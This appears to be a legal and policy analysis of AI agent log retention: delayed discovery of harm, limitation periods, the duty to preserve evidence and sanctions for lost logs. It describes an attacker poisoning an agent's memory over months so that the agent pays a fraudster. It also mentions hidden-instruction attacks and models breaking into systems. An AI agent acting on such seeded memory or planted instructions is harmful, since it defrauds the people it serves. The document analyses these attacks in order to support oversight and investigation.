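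An attacker may corrupt an agent's memory over months by planting false notes a little at a time. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They point out that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises an "incrementally seeded" compromise.

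For example, the fraudster might send the building firm's agent a harmless delivery query in week 1, leading the agent to note that the address belongs to the timber supplier. In week 8, a second email mentions a change of accounting staff, and the agent notes the new contact. In week 30, the new contact sends new bank details, and the agent pays because its notes list the sender as the supplier's contact. When the firm investigates in week 34, a six-month log goes back only to about week 8. The first entry, which made the others believable, is missing, and the surviving log would show the agent reasonably relying on its memory.

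Pustozerova and colleagues argue this without giving a measured case, and they say it is an open question how long activity must be logged. They propose a tamper-resistant record of every read from and write to an agent's memory, with version numbers. This would help only if the versions were kept longer than the ordinary log.

Computer intrusions by people are a reasonable comparison for this kind of attack. Investigators measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects it. The median was 14 days in 2025 investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). That is well within a 30-day window, which is some evidence that short windows are adequate for noisy attacks such as ransomware, in which the attacker often announces the break-in. But the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean operatives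 who had taken jobs as remote IT workers. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that gives intruders lasting access, averaged 393 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that organisations with 90-day logs are "completely blind" in such cases to how the intruder got in.

Harm from bad financial or medical advice often takes the longest to appear, because the outcome depends on events years away. An agent that moves a saver's pension into an unsuitable fund does no visible harm while markets rise. If an agent that manages a patient's appointments wrongly cancels a follow-up scan, the patient may learn of it only when a doctor finds the tumour. By then the patient may have changed doctors and phones, and may not remember that an agent made the bookings. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes more generally that an agent's significant effects may arise after it has stopped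 running.

### How long an injured person has to sue

In *Order of Railroad Telegraphers v. Railway Express Agency* (1944), the US Supreme Court said that limitation periods protect defendants from old claims brought after "evidence has been lost, memories have faded, and witnesses have disappeared". Legislatures set these periods in years, with paper files and human memory in mind.

For some claims, the limitations period starts on the day of the wrongful act or the injury. In *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019), for example, the US Supreme Court held that the one-year period for suing abusive debt collectors runs from the violation, whether or not the debtor knows of it. For many other claims, US courts and legislatures apply a discovery rule, which starts the period when the claimant discovers the injury and its cause, or reasonably should have.

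Many legislatures also set a long-stop, a final deadline that bars a claim even if nobody has discovered the harm. American lawyers call it a statute of repose. Landowners in North Carolina learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, but the company they blamed had sold the site in 1987, and the state's long-stop was ten years. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that federal environmental law did not override the state's deadline. EU product liability law also has long-stops.

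| Claim | Time to file | Counted from | Long-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal injury, California | 2 years | The injury, or its discovery | No general one |
| Medical negligence, California | 1 year | Discovery | 3 years from the injury, with exceptions |
| Breach of warranty in a sale of goods, most US states | 4 years | Usually delivery, whatever the buyer knows | None needed |
| Securities fraud, US federal law | 2 years | Discovery | 5 years from the violation |
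| Errors in background and credit reports, US Fair Credit Reporting Act | 2 years | Discovery | 5 years from the violation |
| Hiring discrimination, US Title VII (complaint to the federal agency) | 180 days, or 300 in most states | The day the applicant learns of the decision | None needed |
| Negligence causing hidden damage other than personal injury, England | 6 years, or 3 if that ends later | The damage, or knowledge of it for the 3 years | 15 years from the negligent act |

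A two-year limitations period is about 24 times as long as a 30-day log retention period, eight times as long as a 90-day one and four times as long as a six-month one. The discovery rule widens the gap by adding the time before the injury is discovered. If a patient in California discovers an injury 420 days after the agent's act, a two-year period ends on day 1,150, more than three years after a 30-day log of the act was deleted.

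Hiring discrimination is the exception, since a six-month log lasts as long as the shorter filing period of 180 days. But if the biased screening agent's pattern takes eight or nine months to appear, the first applicants it rejected in 180-day states are probably too late to complain about their own rejections. Those in 300-day states can still file, but their 30-day logs have been deleted.

The limitation period for suing can also start before the notice delay ends. In *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that not knowing the defendant's identity does not delay the start of that period. A claimant who knows that someone's negligence caused the loss, but does not yet know that an agent was involved or whose it was, may therefore be losing time to sue while the logs that would show this are being deleted.

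### The chance that a log is still there

The simplest way to estimate how often a log survives until someone notices the harm is to assume that notice delays follow an exponential distribution. Under this assumption, the chance that somebody notices tomorrow, given that nobody has yet, stays the same however much time has passed. If the mean delay is m days, the probability that notice takes longer than R days is exp(−R/m), meaning the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power −R/m. A log kept for R days is still there at notice in all the other cases, so its chance of surviving is

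P = 1 − exp(−R/m)

If the time between a harm and its discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 180 days, logs kept for 30 days would still exist at discovery in 15% of cases, logs kept for 90 days in 39%, logs kept for 180 days in 63% and logs kept for one year in 87%. Reaching 90% would require keeping logs for 414 days. Nobody has measured the mean for agents, but 180 days is close to the mean of 176 days implied by Mandiant's espionage cases, which had a median of 122 days, under the same distribution.

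An investigation usually needs logs from several companies. Suppose that a provider keeps its log for 30 days, a tool vendor for 90 and a deployer for 180, and that the harm is discovered within those periods 15%, 39% and 63% of the time. All three logs then survive in 15% of cases, two in 24%, one in 24% and none in 37%. Multiplying the three probabilities would give a 4% chance of having all three logs, which is too low because the same delay applies to each log. All three are available only until the shortest retention period ends, so if the deployer doubled its own period, the chance of having them all would still be 15%.

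The result depends heavily on the mean, as we can see by applying the same formula to delays investigators have measured. The first four rows below assume an exponential distribution, and the last does not.

| Basis for the notice delay | Mean | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions (Mandiant, median 14 days) | 20 days | 77% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
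| Illustration | 180 days | 15% | 39% | 63% | 87% | 98% |
| BRICKSTORM intrusions (Mandiant) | 393 days | 7% | 20% | 37% | 60% | 84% |
| Open-source vulnerabilities (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | 1,501 days | 2% | 6% | 11% | 22% | 39% |
| Mixture: half the harms average 30 days, half 330 | 180 days | 36% | 59% | 71% | 83% | 95% |

These figures are rough, because a vulnerability's lifetime ends when it is repaired, which may be before anyone suffers harm or long afterwards, and Mandiant counts only intrusions that were eventually detected.

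The exponential shape is an assumption, and studies of software disagree about it. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it fitted their data on vulnerabilities well up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98% of the data, and better than the alternatives they tested. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found a roughly exponential pattern for ordinary bugs, but with more very old bugs than the curve predicts. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025), which measured how long Java projects took to resolve vulnerabilities inherited from other people's code, rejected the exponential.

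The lifetimes of Qu's kernel bugs averaged 2.1 years, with a longer tail than an exponential distribution with the same mean. Of these bugs, 57% were found within a year and 4.2% lasted ten years or more. The exponential distribution would have 38% found within a year and under 1% lasting ten.

With the mean held fixed, a longer tail therefore makes short windows look better and long windows look worse. The last row of the table has the same 180-day mean as the illustration, but half the harms come to light quickly and half slowly. A 30-day log is more than twice as likely to still exist when the harm is discovered. But a 90% chance requires keeping logs for 531 days instead of 414, and the missing logs mostly belong to slow harms such as hidden code flaws and corrupted memory.

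Estimates of the mean time to discover harms caused by agents are also likely to be too low for some years. Qu notes that a bug introduced in 2022 cannot yet have a ten-year lifetime. Similarly, companies have used agents widely only for a short time, so any agent harm on record in 2026 was noticed fairly soon.

This weakens the case for the short but extendable retention period that Ezell and colleagues accept, because a provider cannot extend the retention of a log it has already deleted. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days and harms take 180 days on average to discover, the extension would come too late in 85% of cases. Under zero data retention, R is zero and the chance that the provider has the record is also zero. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Those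 rules would do little to prevent mistakes by an approved customer's agent.

### A faulty access check, from day 0 to day 700

Suppose a software supplier builds an online portal for a lettings company. On day 0 a developer has a coding agent write the page where tenants view their documents. The page checks that a visitor has signed in, but not that the requested document belongs to that visitor. The supplier releases the page the same day, and it works normally for tenants who open only their own documents.

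On day 420 an attacker opens an account, changes the document number in the web address and downloads everyone's passports and bank statements. The lettings company pays to notify its tenants and loses several landlords as clients. It sues the supplier on day 700. The AI provider kept its log of the coding session for 30 days, the supplier kept its transcripts for 90 days, and the code history is permanent.

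With a mean notice delay of 180 days, about one case in ten would take this long. Even if the company noticed the theft within an hour, the provider's log had already been gone for 390 days and the supplier's transcript for 330 days.

| Question in the lawsuit | Evidence on day 700 |
|---|---|
| What was wrong with the page? | The code history has the exact lines |
| When did the flaw enter the code? | The date on the saved change |
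| Did an agent write it? | Perhaps a label on the change |
| Did a person review it? | The code-hosting site's review record, if the supplier used one |
| Did the attacker use this flaw? | The portal's access records, if somebody saved them after the attack |
| What did the developer ask for? | Nothing beyond the developer's memory |
| Did the agent warn that the check was incomplete? | Nothing, unless the warning is in the code or the review |
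| Which model, instructions and outside documents did the agent work from? | Perhaps invoices and saved configuration files |

The first two answers are strong because an expert can run the old version of the page and show the court that it exposes other people's documents. An ordinary access check fails the same way every time, whereas an agent's results vary from run to run.

Tracing the flaw to an agent is harder, but there is an established method. Vibe Security Radar, the Georgia Tech project behind the count of 35 catalogue entries, starts from the change that fixed a flaw. It uses "git blame", a command that shows which change last touched each line, to find the change that introduced the flaw, and looks there for the signature of an AI tool. A language model checks whether that change caused the vulnerability.

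*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-labelled security fixes, points out that a line naming an AI tool as co-author is only a declaration that the tool was involved. A change made through an agent's own account is better evidence of its involvement. Neither shows how much of the code the agent wrote or whether a person rewrote it afterwards.

The lettings company may not need any of that to win against the supplier. The supplier delivered a page with an elementary flaw, and it would be in much the same position if an employee had typed every line. The missing transcript matters more for judging how serious the fault was. Suppose the agent had told the developer that the page lacked an ownership check and offered to add one, and the developer had replied that it could wait. On day 700 only the developer can describe that exchange, which could show that the flaw was a conscious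 risk rather than a careless mistake and, in some states, allow punitive damages.

A negligence claim with a two-year limitation period is still in time on day 700, even if the period started on day 0. A warranty claim may be too late. The sales code in most US states sets a four-year period, which normally runs from delivery, but lets the parties shorten it to as little as one year. Courts disagree about when the code covers software, but if it applies and the contract shortens the period to one year, the warranty claim expired on day 365, 55 days before the attack.

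The deletions most weaken the supplier's own claim against the AI provider. To recover what it has to pay the lettings company, the supplier would first have to overcome any liability limits in its contract with the provider. It would then have to show that the agent was defective, for example because it left out a check that the developer had expressly requested. The provider could answer that the request was vague, that the supplier had instructed the agent to keep the code short, or that a document in the project misled the agent. The session log would have been strong evidence of which of these was true. The supplier has the burden of proof, so it will probably bear the whole loss unless the court accepts the developer's recollection.

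## When the duty to preserve logs begins

The AI provider and the software supplier in the lettings example probably did nothing unlawful when they deleted their records of the coding session. On day 30 and day 90, neither had any reason to expect a lawsuit. Unless a specific law or contract requires otherwise, a private company in the US may delete its own records until it reasonably anticipates litigation. From then on, it has a duty to preserve relevant records. A claimant who complains about a missing log has to show that this duty began before the log was lost.

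### What the courts ask

Judges developed the duty to preserve evidence in their decisions, and no federal rule defines it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what courts can do about lost electronic evidence but leaves the judge-made duty in place, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). In a note quoted in the Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* (2015), the committee that drafted the current version explained that the rule does not cover evidence lost before the duty began.

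The best-known statement of the test comes from an employment case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader at the bank UBS, filed a discrimination charge with the federal employment agency in August 2001 and sued six months later. Several backup tapes of her colleagues' emails then turned out to be missing. Scheindlin (2003) held that the duty begins when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to future litigation.

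Judge Scheindlin found that UBS's duty to preserve began in April 2001, four months before Zubulake filed her charge. By then colleagues were labelling emails about her as privileged legal communications, although no lawyer had received them, and her supervisor later admitted that a lawsuit had been "in the back of my head". Almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake had recognised the risk of a suit. If only one or two employees had, the whole firm would not generally have been under a duty.

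Courts disagree about how likely a lawsuit must be before the duty to preserve begins. *Case Law on Elements of a Potential Preservation Rule* (Kuperman, 2010), a survey of the decisions for the rules committee, found that judges across the country stated the general test in much the same words. However, a federal court in Colorado required more than a mere possibility, because litigation is "an ever-present possibility" in American society, and one in California required that the suit be probable. A Maryland court required only reasonable anticipation, and a Delaware court held that the duty can begin many years before anyone sues.

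Once the duty begins, it covers relevant evidence that already exists and any that the party creates later. Scheindlin limited it to unique material, mainly from the "key players" in the dispute, because a duty to keep every email and backup tape "would cripple large corporations". For an agent, this means that unless the runtime shortened the message list during a session, a company need not save every call to the model, because the last call contains most of the others.

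The duty to keep later records could help with slow harms such as biased screening. If a rejected applicant complains, the employer must keep the screening agent's relevant logs from then on. At ten applicants from each group a month, eight or nine months of logs might reveal a pattern of bias, provided nobody changes the agent. They would not show why the agent rejected the person who complained, unless the complaint came before the original log expired.

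The duty generally lasts until the dispute ends, including any appeals, or until nobody can reasonably expect a claim any more. The parties can also agree to narrow it, with the court's approval. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI could stop saving new ChatGPT output from September 26, 2025, but had to keep what it had already saved.

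Claimants have the same duty, and it often starts earlier for them because they decide when to sue. Mark Silvestri crashed a borrowed car in 1994 and blamed General Motors because the airbag hadn't inflated. Within weeks, an expert working for his lawyer warned that "General Motors needs to see the car". But the car's owner passed it to an insurer, a repair shop bought and fixed it, and General Motors first heard about the accident almost three years later, when Silvestri sued.

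In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp* (Niemeyer, 2001), the appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case. Silvestri argued that he had never owned the car. The court held that someone who anticipates litigation but does not control the evidence must still tell the other side where it is or that it may soon disappear. The building firm could face the same problem if it sues the company that sold it the agent. From the day it considers suing, it has to stop its own computers from deleting session files. If it knows that a tool vendor will soon delete a record that the firm cannot save, *Silvestri* suggests that the firm should warn the seller.

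### The argument that routine deletion breaches nothing

These rules support a simple argument in defence of short default windows:

1. The duty to preserve begins when a company reasonably anticipates litigation.
2. A company seldom anticipates litigation over an event until something draws its attention to that event.
3. When a harm is slow to surface, this happens after the default window has closed.
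4. Routine deletion of the log therefore came before the duty began, and breached nothing.

In the invoice case, the real supplier called about 120 days after the payment. If the provider deleted its log on day 30, that was about 90 days before anyone outside the fraud knew there was a problem. A provider with no other reason for suspicion would almost certainly not have breached any duty by deleting the log.

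It is settled law that the duty to preserve logs depends on anticipation of litigation. A separate legal obligation to keep records does not automatically change this, and under the committee's note its effect is decided case by case. However, the Judicature article suggests that if a law required the records in order to protect people like the claimant, a court may conclude that the company should have foreseen a claim.

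Even when a harm is slow to surface, the company may get early notice, because notice depends on when the company learns of the problem, and the victim may learn much later. Anthropic's staff found the break-ins by its models in the company's own transcripts, while the two victims they managed to reach had noticed nothing. Once staff found the break-ins, Anthropic had good reason to expect claims, and it still had the transcripts.

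The argument's weakest assumption is that the duty to preserve logs begins only when something draws the company's attention to the event. The test also covers what the company should have known, and a company can be warned in several ways without the injured person making a claim.

### What counts as notice

Suppose the provider's automated monitor flags the session in which the agent overwrote the supplier's bank details, but nobody reads the flag. There is no clear authority on whether an unread flag starts the duty. An unread flag seems closer to a suspicion held by one or two employees than to the shared expectation of a lawsuit at UBS, and a provider with millions of flags could plausibly argue that it had no reason to know about this one.

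If an engineer reads the flag and writes an incident report, the claimant has a stronger argument that the duty to preserve has begun. In 2010, a panel of specialists in electronic evidence proposed that the duty should start when a party prepares an incident report or hires an expert or a lawyer in anticipation of a claim. The current rule doesn't list these triggers, but an incident report can still help show when the duty began. US law shields "work product", meaning documents that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation, and some of the courts in Kuperman's survey treated this as the same anticipation that starts the duty to preserve. A provider that withholds its incident report as work product may therefore be conceding that it expected a lawsuit when it wrote the report.

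This gives companies a reason not to review their alerts, because a provider that does takes on duties that a less careful competitor avoids. The "should have known" part of the test is meant to prevent this, but the competitor's deleted logs may have held the best evidence of what it should have known.

A complaint from a user is easier to assess. If the building firm writes that the agent changed an account number and asks for its money back, the seller should expect a claim. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's guide to litigation holds for AI records, lists awareness of a potential claim as a trigger, along with a complaint or a subpoena. A support ticket asking how to undo a change is a much weaker sign of a claim. Even the Maryland court accepted that a dispute does not by itself mean the parties should expect litigation.

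A similar incident at another customer could be the most important trigger for the duty to preserve logs. Suppose a flaw in the seller's agent causes losses at ten firms on the same day, and the time each firm takes to notice is independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 180 days. The chance that any particular firm notices within a 30-day window is 15%, as before, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − exp(−10 × 30/180), or 81%. If the first complaint obliged the seller to save the logs of all ten, most of the evidence that routine deletion would otherwise destroy would survive.

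It is uncertain whether the first firm's complaint obliges the seller to preserve the other nine firms' logs. Those logs may be relevant to the first firm's claim because they help show that the product was defective, but the seller will object to the cost of saving every customer's data over one complaint. The other nine firms would have to show that the seller should have anticipated their own claims. They could cite *Phillip M. Adams & Associates v. Dell* (2009), in which a federal court in Utah held that Toshiba's well-publicised settlement over faulty floppy-disk components had put the whole industry on notice. Another manufacturer therefore had a duty to preserve evidence years before anyone sued it, though few decisions go that far.

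A published flaw in a model usually gives weaker notice. Researchers constantly report new ways to trick agents with hidden instructions, and the California court in Kuperman's survey held that "a general concern over litigation" does not trigger the duty. If publication were enough, every provider and deployer would have to keep everything permanently. The duty should begin once a company finds in its own logs that somebody has used the flaw against a customer, because it then knows of a particular injury.

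A regulator's formal demand almost certainly triggers the duty to preserve logs. Kilpatrick lists a formal investigation order as a trigger, and the 2010 panel included civil investigative demands, which US agencies use to obtain documents before bringing a case. The duty covers only the subject of the inquiry, so an investigation into how agents handle children's data would not obviously require a company to keep payment logs. Private claimants may still benefit, because logs saved for a regulator will probably still exist when they ask for them.

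### Whose duty it is

The duty to preserve has the same limit as discovery, so a deployer can be responsible for a log on the provider's servers if the deployer controls that log. According to the Judicature article, a contractual right to obtain records is enough control to justify sanctions if a party with that right lets the records disappear.

One of its examples involved a company that split in two during bankruptcy. One half inherited a securities lawsuit and the other inherited the computers, then lost much of the data in an upgrade. The court penalised the half being sued, partly because an agreement gave it access to the other half's files. In another case, a party stopped paying the company that stored its data, and the company deleted the data. A deployer that cancels its agent subscription during a dispute and loses the workspace and its history would be in a similar position.

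Whether a deployer controls logs held by its provider depends largely on the contract. Subject to Inquiry suggests that a right to export data, a right to extend the retention period, or the practical ability to get the provider to suspend deletion may amount to control. The deployer may have none of these powers over a copy that the provider keeps only to detect misuse. Under zero data retention, the provider normally has no copy, which leaves the deployer responsible for whatever it recorded itself.

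The duty is even harder to apply to agents that employees use without permission. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026), an American law firm's guide, warns that the duty covers relevant data within the company's control even if its IT and legal departments don't know about the tool. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) describes a narrower duty in England and Wales, where data from unapproved tools will often fall outside the employer's duty unless it is on devices the employer controls. English practice is more explicit about vendors. In the main business courts, a party must take reasonable steps to stop third parties from deleting documents they hold on its behalf.

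If the building firm sues only the company that sold it the agent, the provider of the underlying model is not a party. A company outside a lawsuit generally has no duty to keep evidence for it, and Rule 37(e) applies only to parties. The firm then has a few ways to reach the provider's log, all of them slow or weak:

- **A preservation letter** asks the provider to keep specified records. Anyone can send one immediately. If the letter describes a claim against the provider itself, the provider can hardly deny that it anticipated litigation. If the provider has no prospect of being sued, the letter is little more than a request.
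- **A subpoena** is compulsory, but in federal court a claimant normally cannot send one until a lawsuit has begun and the parties have met to plan discovery. It cannot recover a log that the provider has already deleted, and judges must protect outsiders from undue burden.
- **A petition before suing**, under Rule 27, asks a federal court to secure evidence for someone who cannot yet bring a case. The petitioner normally has to give 21 days' notice of the hearing. A victim who discovered the loss on day 5 and served the petition on day 6 would get a hearing on day 27 at the earliest, three days before a 30-day log expires.

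Providers may also cite the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that prevents many online services from giving the content of customers' communications to private litigants without consent. How far the Act covers AI services is unsettled. The building firm could consent to the release of its own sessions, but the timber supplier could not do so on the firm's behalf.

Whichever route the claimant uses, the provider has to be able to find the right session. A letter that gives the account, time and session identifier is far more useful than one asking for "all records of the agent", but the claimant may not have those details.

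### How to put an agent's records on hold

A litigation hold is an instruction to suspend routine deletion. Kilpatrick, drawing on recent decisions, advises that the notice has to identify where the records are and tell people to switch off automatic deletion, rather than just telling employees to "save everything." Kilpatrick adds that the company's lawyers have to check that this happens.

To preserve an agent's logs, lawyers first have to learn what each tool stores. Lawler, Hamilton and Niemczura (2025), in *It's time to address preservation of generative AI prompts and outputs*, give the example of a program that summarises meetings. The program first makes a transcript, which might be stored in the organiser's files, on the company network or across the participants' accounts. They recommend involving lawyers before a company adopts a tool, since preservation may be difficult to arrange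 afterwards.

An agent's records need different treatment depending on where they are:

| Record | What could destroy it | What the hold needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's copy of the model calls | The default window, often 30 days | Ask the provider to suspend deletion, and export what the contract allows |
| Audit logs for a business account | Expiry after 30 days, in OpenAI's case | Download them immediately and keep downloading |
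| Session files on laptops | Automatic clean-up, or IT staff wiping a departing employee's machine | Copy the files and change the setting |
| Memory and instruction files | The agent's next task | Copy them before anyone uses the agent again |
| Tool vendors' records | Each vendor's own schedule | Write to each vendor |

Scheindlin suggested that a party could take a mirror image of its computer system when the duty begins. This would work well for agents, because an agent that keeps working may rewrite the notes that explain its earlier behaviour. A notice to employees will not stop an agent that has permission to clean up old files, so somebody has to change its instructions or remove its access.

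A rolling deletion schedule keeps deleting logs while people discuss the hold. Under a 30-day window, the company has the previous 30 days of logs when the duty begins, and it loses the oldest day of logs with each day of delay. If it takes ten days to stop deletion, it loses a third of what it had. Unlike the earlier routine deletions, these happen after the duty has begun.

### The New York Times and ChatExplorer

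The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, lost about five months of AI logs because someone misunderstood a retention setting. The newspaper built an internal tool, ChatExplorer, to give its staff access to OpenAI's models through the API. After a brief period of limited use, the tool became generally available to employees on December 13, 2023, two weeks before the newspaper sued.

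According to the Times, its in-house lawyers ordered a hold on the ChatExplorer logs. The employee who had to carry it out believed that a one-year retention policy already protected the logs, but they were in a storage area with a 90-day limit. The newspaper lost the logs from November 2023 to March 2024. When it discovered the mistake, it moved the remaining logs to an area with a 360-day limit and began copying them to Amazon storage with a ten-year limit.

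The 90-day window was long enough to preserve the logs. Logs from the start of November 2023 would have expired at the end of January 2024, about a month after the Times sued, so a working hold could have saved them and all later logs. Logs up to March were lost, which implies that deletion continued until around the end of June, about six months into the lawsuit. A hold notice existed throughout this time, but apparently nobody had checked the setting.

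In July 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to order the Times to hand over all its ChatExplorer logs. OpenAI also wanted to question a Times representative under oath for four hours about the missing logs. The companies argued that the logs would show journalists using the models in beneficial ways, which would support their defence that training on the newspaper's articles was fair use. In *Opinion & Order Re* (Wang, 2025), Magistrate Judge Wang refused both requests and answered that the fair-use defence concerns what the companies did with the articles, not what the newspaper's staff did with the models.

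Even if the logs had been relevant, Wang would have found the request excessive. The newspaper had more than 80,000 entries, and its lawyers would have had to check each one for confidential legal or journalistic material. Wang estimated that, at one minute per entry, this would take 1,333 hours and cost more than $1 million.

Because the surviving logs were irrelevant, the missing ones were too, and Wang held that their inadvertent loss did not trigger Rule 37(e). The Times avoided a penalty because the logs were irrelevant to this particular lawsuit, and the ruling did not find that its hold had been adequate. In a dispute over the building firm's payment, the log of the agent's session would be the main evidence of what the agent did, so a firm that lost it through the same mistake could not rely on this reasoning.

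## What courts do when a party has lost its logs

If the New York Times's missing logs had been relevant, Judge Wang would have had to apply the tests in Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence. To get any remedy, the claimant has to pass the first three tests below and one of the last two, which lead to different remedies.

| What the court must find | How a claim over an agent's log would fail |
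|---|---|
| The party should have preserved the log for the lawsuit | Routine deletion removed it before anyone anticipated a claim |
| The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps | The party stopped deletion promptly, and a vendor's fault destroyed the log anyway |
| Nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery | A copy survives on a laptop, in an export or with the model's provider |
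| Either: the loss prejudices the other side | Other records show the same facts, or nobody can say what the log would have added |
| Or: the party intended to deprive the other side of it | Somebody forgot to change a setting |

If the loss prejudices the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or tell the jury that it may or must presume so. This is called an adverse inference. In that case the judge may also dismiss the claimant's case or enter a default judgment, which means the defendant loses without a trial.

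Suppose the company that sold the building firm its agent keeps session logs for 180 days. The real supplier rings 120 days after the payment, and the firm complains to the seller on day 125. The seller's lawyers email the staff telling them to keep everything, but nobody changes the deletion setting. The log of the payment is deleted on day 180, and the firm sues in federal court.

### Reasonable steps and surviving copies

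The firm's complaint started the seller's duty to preserve on day 125, while the log still existed. If the seller had kept logs for only 90 days, the firm's request for a remedy would have failed at the first test.

Whether the seller took reasonable steps depends on what it did, and its intentions are irrelevant at this stage. The committee that drafted the rule wrote that it "does not call for perfection" and asked judges to allow for a party's resources and experience of litigation. A software company would therefore have less excuse than a small building firm. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of roughly the first hundred decisions under the rule, describes *Marten Transport v. Plattform Advertising*, in which the court excused a company that lost a computer's browsing history when the computer was routinely replaced. By contrast, the court in *O'Berry v. Turner* held that a company's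 minimal effort to look after the one paper copy of some electronic data was not enough.

Emailing staff but leaving automatic deletion running looks closer to the conduct in *O'Berry*. Subject to Inquiry noted in August 2026 that courts did not appear to have considered yet which steps to preserve AI records are reasonable.

The seller may do better to argue that the log isn't lost. An agent's records are usually spread across several companies, and under Rule 37(e) evidence that turns up elsewhere isn't lost. The Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* cites a 2015 appeal decision that found no spoliation where a party had destroyed backups of emergency-call recordings but other copies remained. If the firm's laptop still has the session file, the seller faces no consequences under the rule for its carelessness.

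The building firm also has to look for substitutes for the lost logs before it asks for a remedy. In *Fiteq v. Venture Corporation*, the party complaining of lost evidence had never questioned a key witness under oath, and the court refused to apply the rule. The firm should therefore question the seller's engineers and ask the model's provider for its records, even if it expects to find nothing.

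Rerunning the agent's task is too unreliable to replace the log, but the bank's records can replace the part that showed the time and amount of the payment. The reasoning trace and the approval request are still missing, and the court would assess the harm from losing them.

Under this test, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction for a company that tries to destroy evidence but fails, because the evidence survives. A seller might, for example, wipe its own log without realising that the provider still has the model calls. The judge would then have to rely on other powers, such as the court's inherent power to punish bad faith.

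### What a judge can do about a careless loss

If the log really is gone, the court can order measures to cure the prejudice even if the firm doesn't prove that the seller acted deliberately. *Amended Rule 37(e)* gives examples from the early cases. In *Cahill v. Dart*, the judge barred a party from testifying about what a missing stretch of video had shown. In *Morrison v. Veale*, a former employee who had not preserved her time cards could not challenge their accuracy. Other courts have made the party that lost the evidence pay the legal costs of the dispute over it.

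An order like the one in *Cahill* could help the building firm a great deal. The seller's best defence is that the approval request showed the bookkeeper both account numbers. If the judge bars the seller's witnesses from describing a screen that the lost log would have recorded, the seller may have little evidence left to support that defence.

The judge could also let the firm tell the jury that the log existed when the firm complained and that the seller let it disappear. In *Muhammad v. Mathena*, where a video was missing, the judge planned to tell jurors that the man who wanted the video was not at fault for its loss and that they should not hold the lack of objective evidence against his account.

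According to Allman (2024), judges need a finding of specific intent for curative measures that are "tantamount to a sanction", as they do for an adverse inference. It is hard to tell which measures go that far, because a jury that hears about a deleted log may infer that its contents were damaging even without an instruction. In an antitrust case over airline baggage fees, the judge excluded evidence of lost records because it would have turned the trial into one about discovery practices.

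### Proving prejudice when nobody has read the log

To show prejudice, the firm has to explain what a log it has never seen would have added. The drafting committee did not assign the burden of proof to either side. It left judges to decide how to assess prejudice in each case, and they have set very different standards.

The strictest test is the one Wang cited in the ChatExplorer ruling. According to Kilpatrick, it comes from a 2022 decision about Keurig coffee pods and requires a party to show that the lost information would "affirmatively support" its claim. In *McQueen v. Aramark*, it was enough that the loss "may very well have an effect" on the claim. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, a Plantronics executive had deleted a huge number of emails in bad faith. The court fined the company $3 million and made it prove that the emails were irrelevant.

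The Keurig standard is especially hard to meet for agent logs. The author of a lost email can describe it, and usually a recipient can too. In *Shaffer v. Gaither*, witnesses who had read some missing text messages could testify about them, and the jury was free to disbelieve them. But often nobody has read an agent's reasoning trace. The bookkeeper saw a one-sentence report, and the seller's staff had no reason to open the session until the complaint arrived.

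The firm would have to rely on indirect evidence. It could show that the same agent, in other customers' surviving sessions, didn't display old account numbers when it asked for approval. It could also use the seller's design documents, or a screenshot if the bookkeeper happened to take one. None of this proves what the trace contained, but it makes the firm's account of the approval request more than a guess, and a judge who demands much more lets the party that lost the log benefit from the loss.

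Defendants also argue that missing records don't matter when so many others survive. In filings collected in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Google argued that the plaintiffs had not explained why its deleted chats would contain anything that its contracts, emails and presentations did not. When Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs in 2025, the company argued that it had destroyed few conversations compared with the "tens of billions" it was keeping (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

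The strength of this argument depends on the type of claim. If the employer with the biased screening agent loses three of its twelve months of logs, it still has records of 90 applicants from each group, just enough to show the pattern. Someone who applied in the missing months can still use that pattern, but the record of their own rejection is gone. The building firm's dispute is over a single payment, recorded in only one log, so the seller's other sessions are a poor substitute.

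### Why negligence stopped being enough

Before December 2015, careless loss of evidence could lead to an adverse inference in several parts of the US. The leading decision was *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp* (Cabranes, 2002). Residential Funding had promised to produce its emails from backup tapes in a contract dispute about events in late 1998. It produced none from October to December 1998, the relevant months, and blamed technical problems. It handed over the tapes three days before the trial, and within four days DeGeorge's contractor had located 950,000 emails from November and December.

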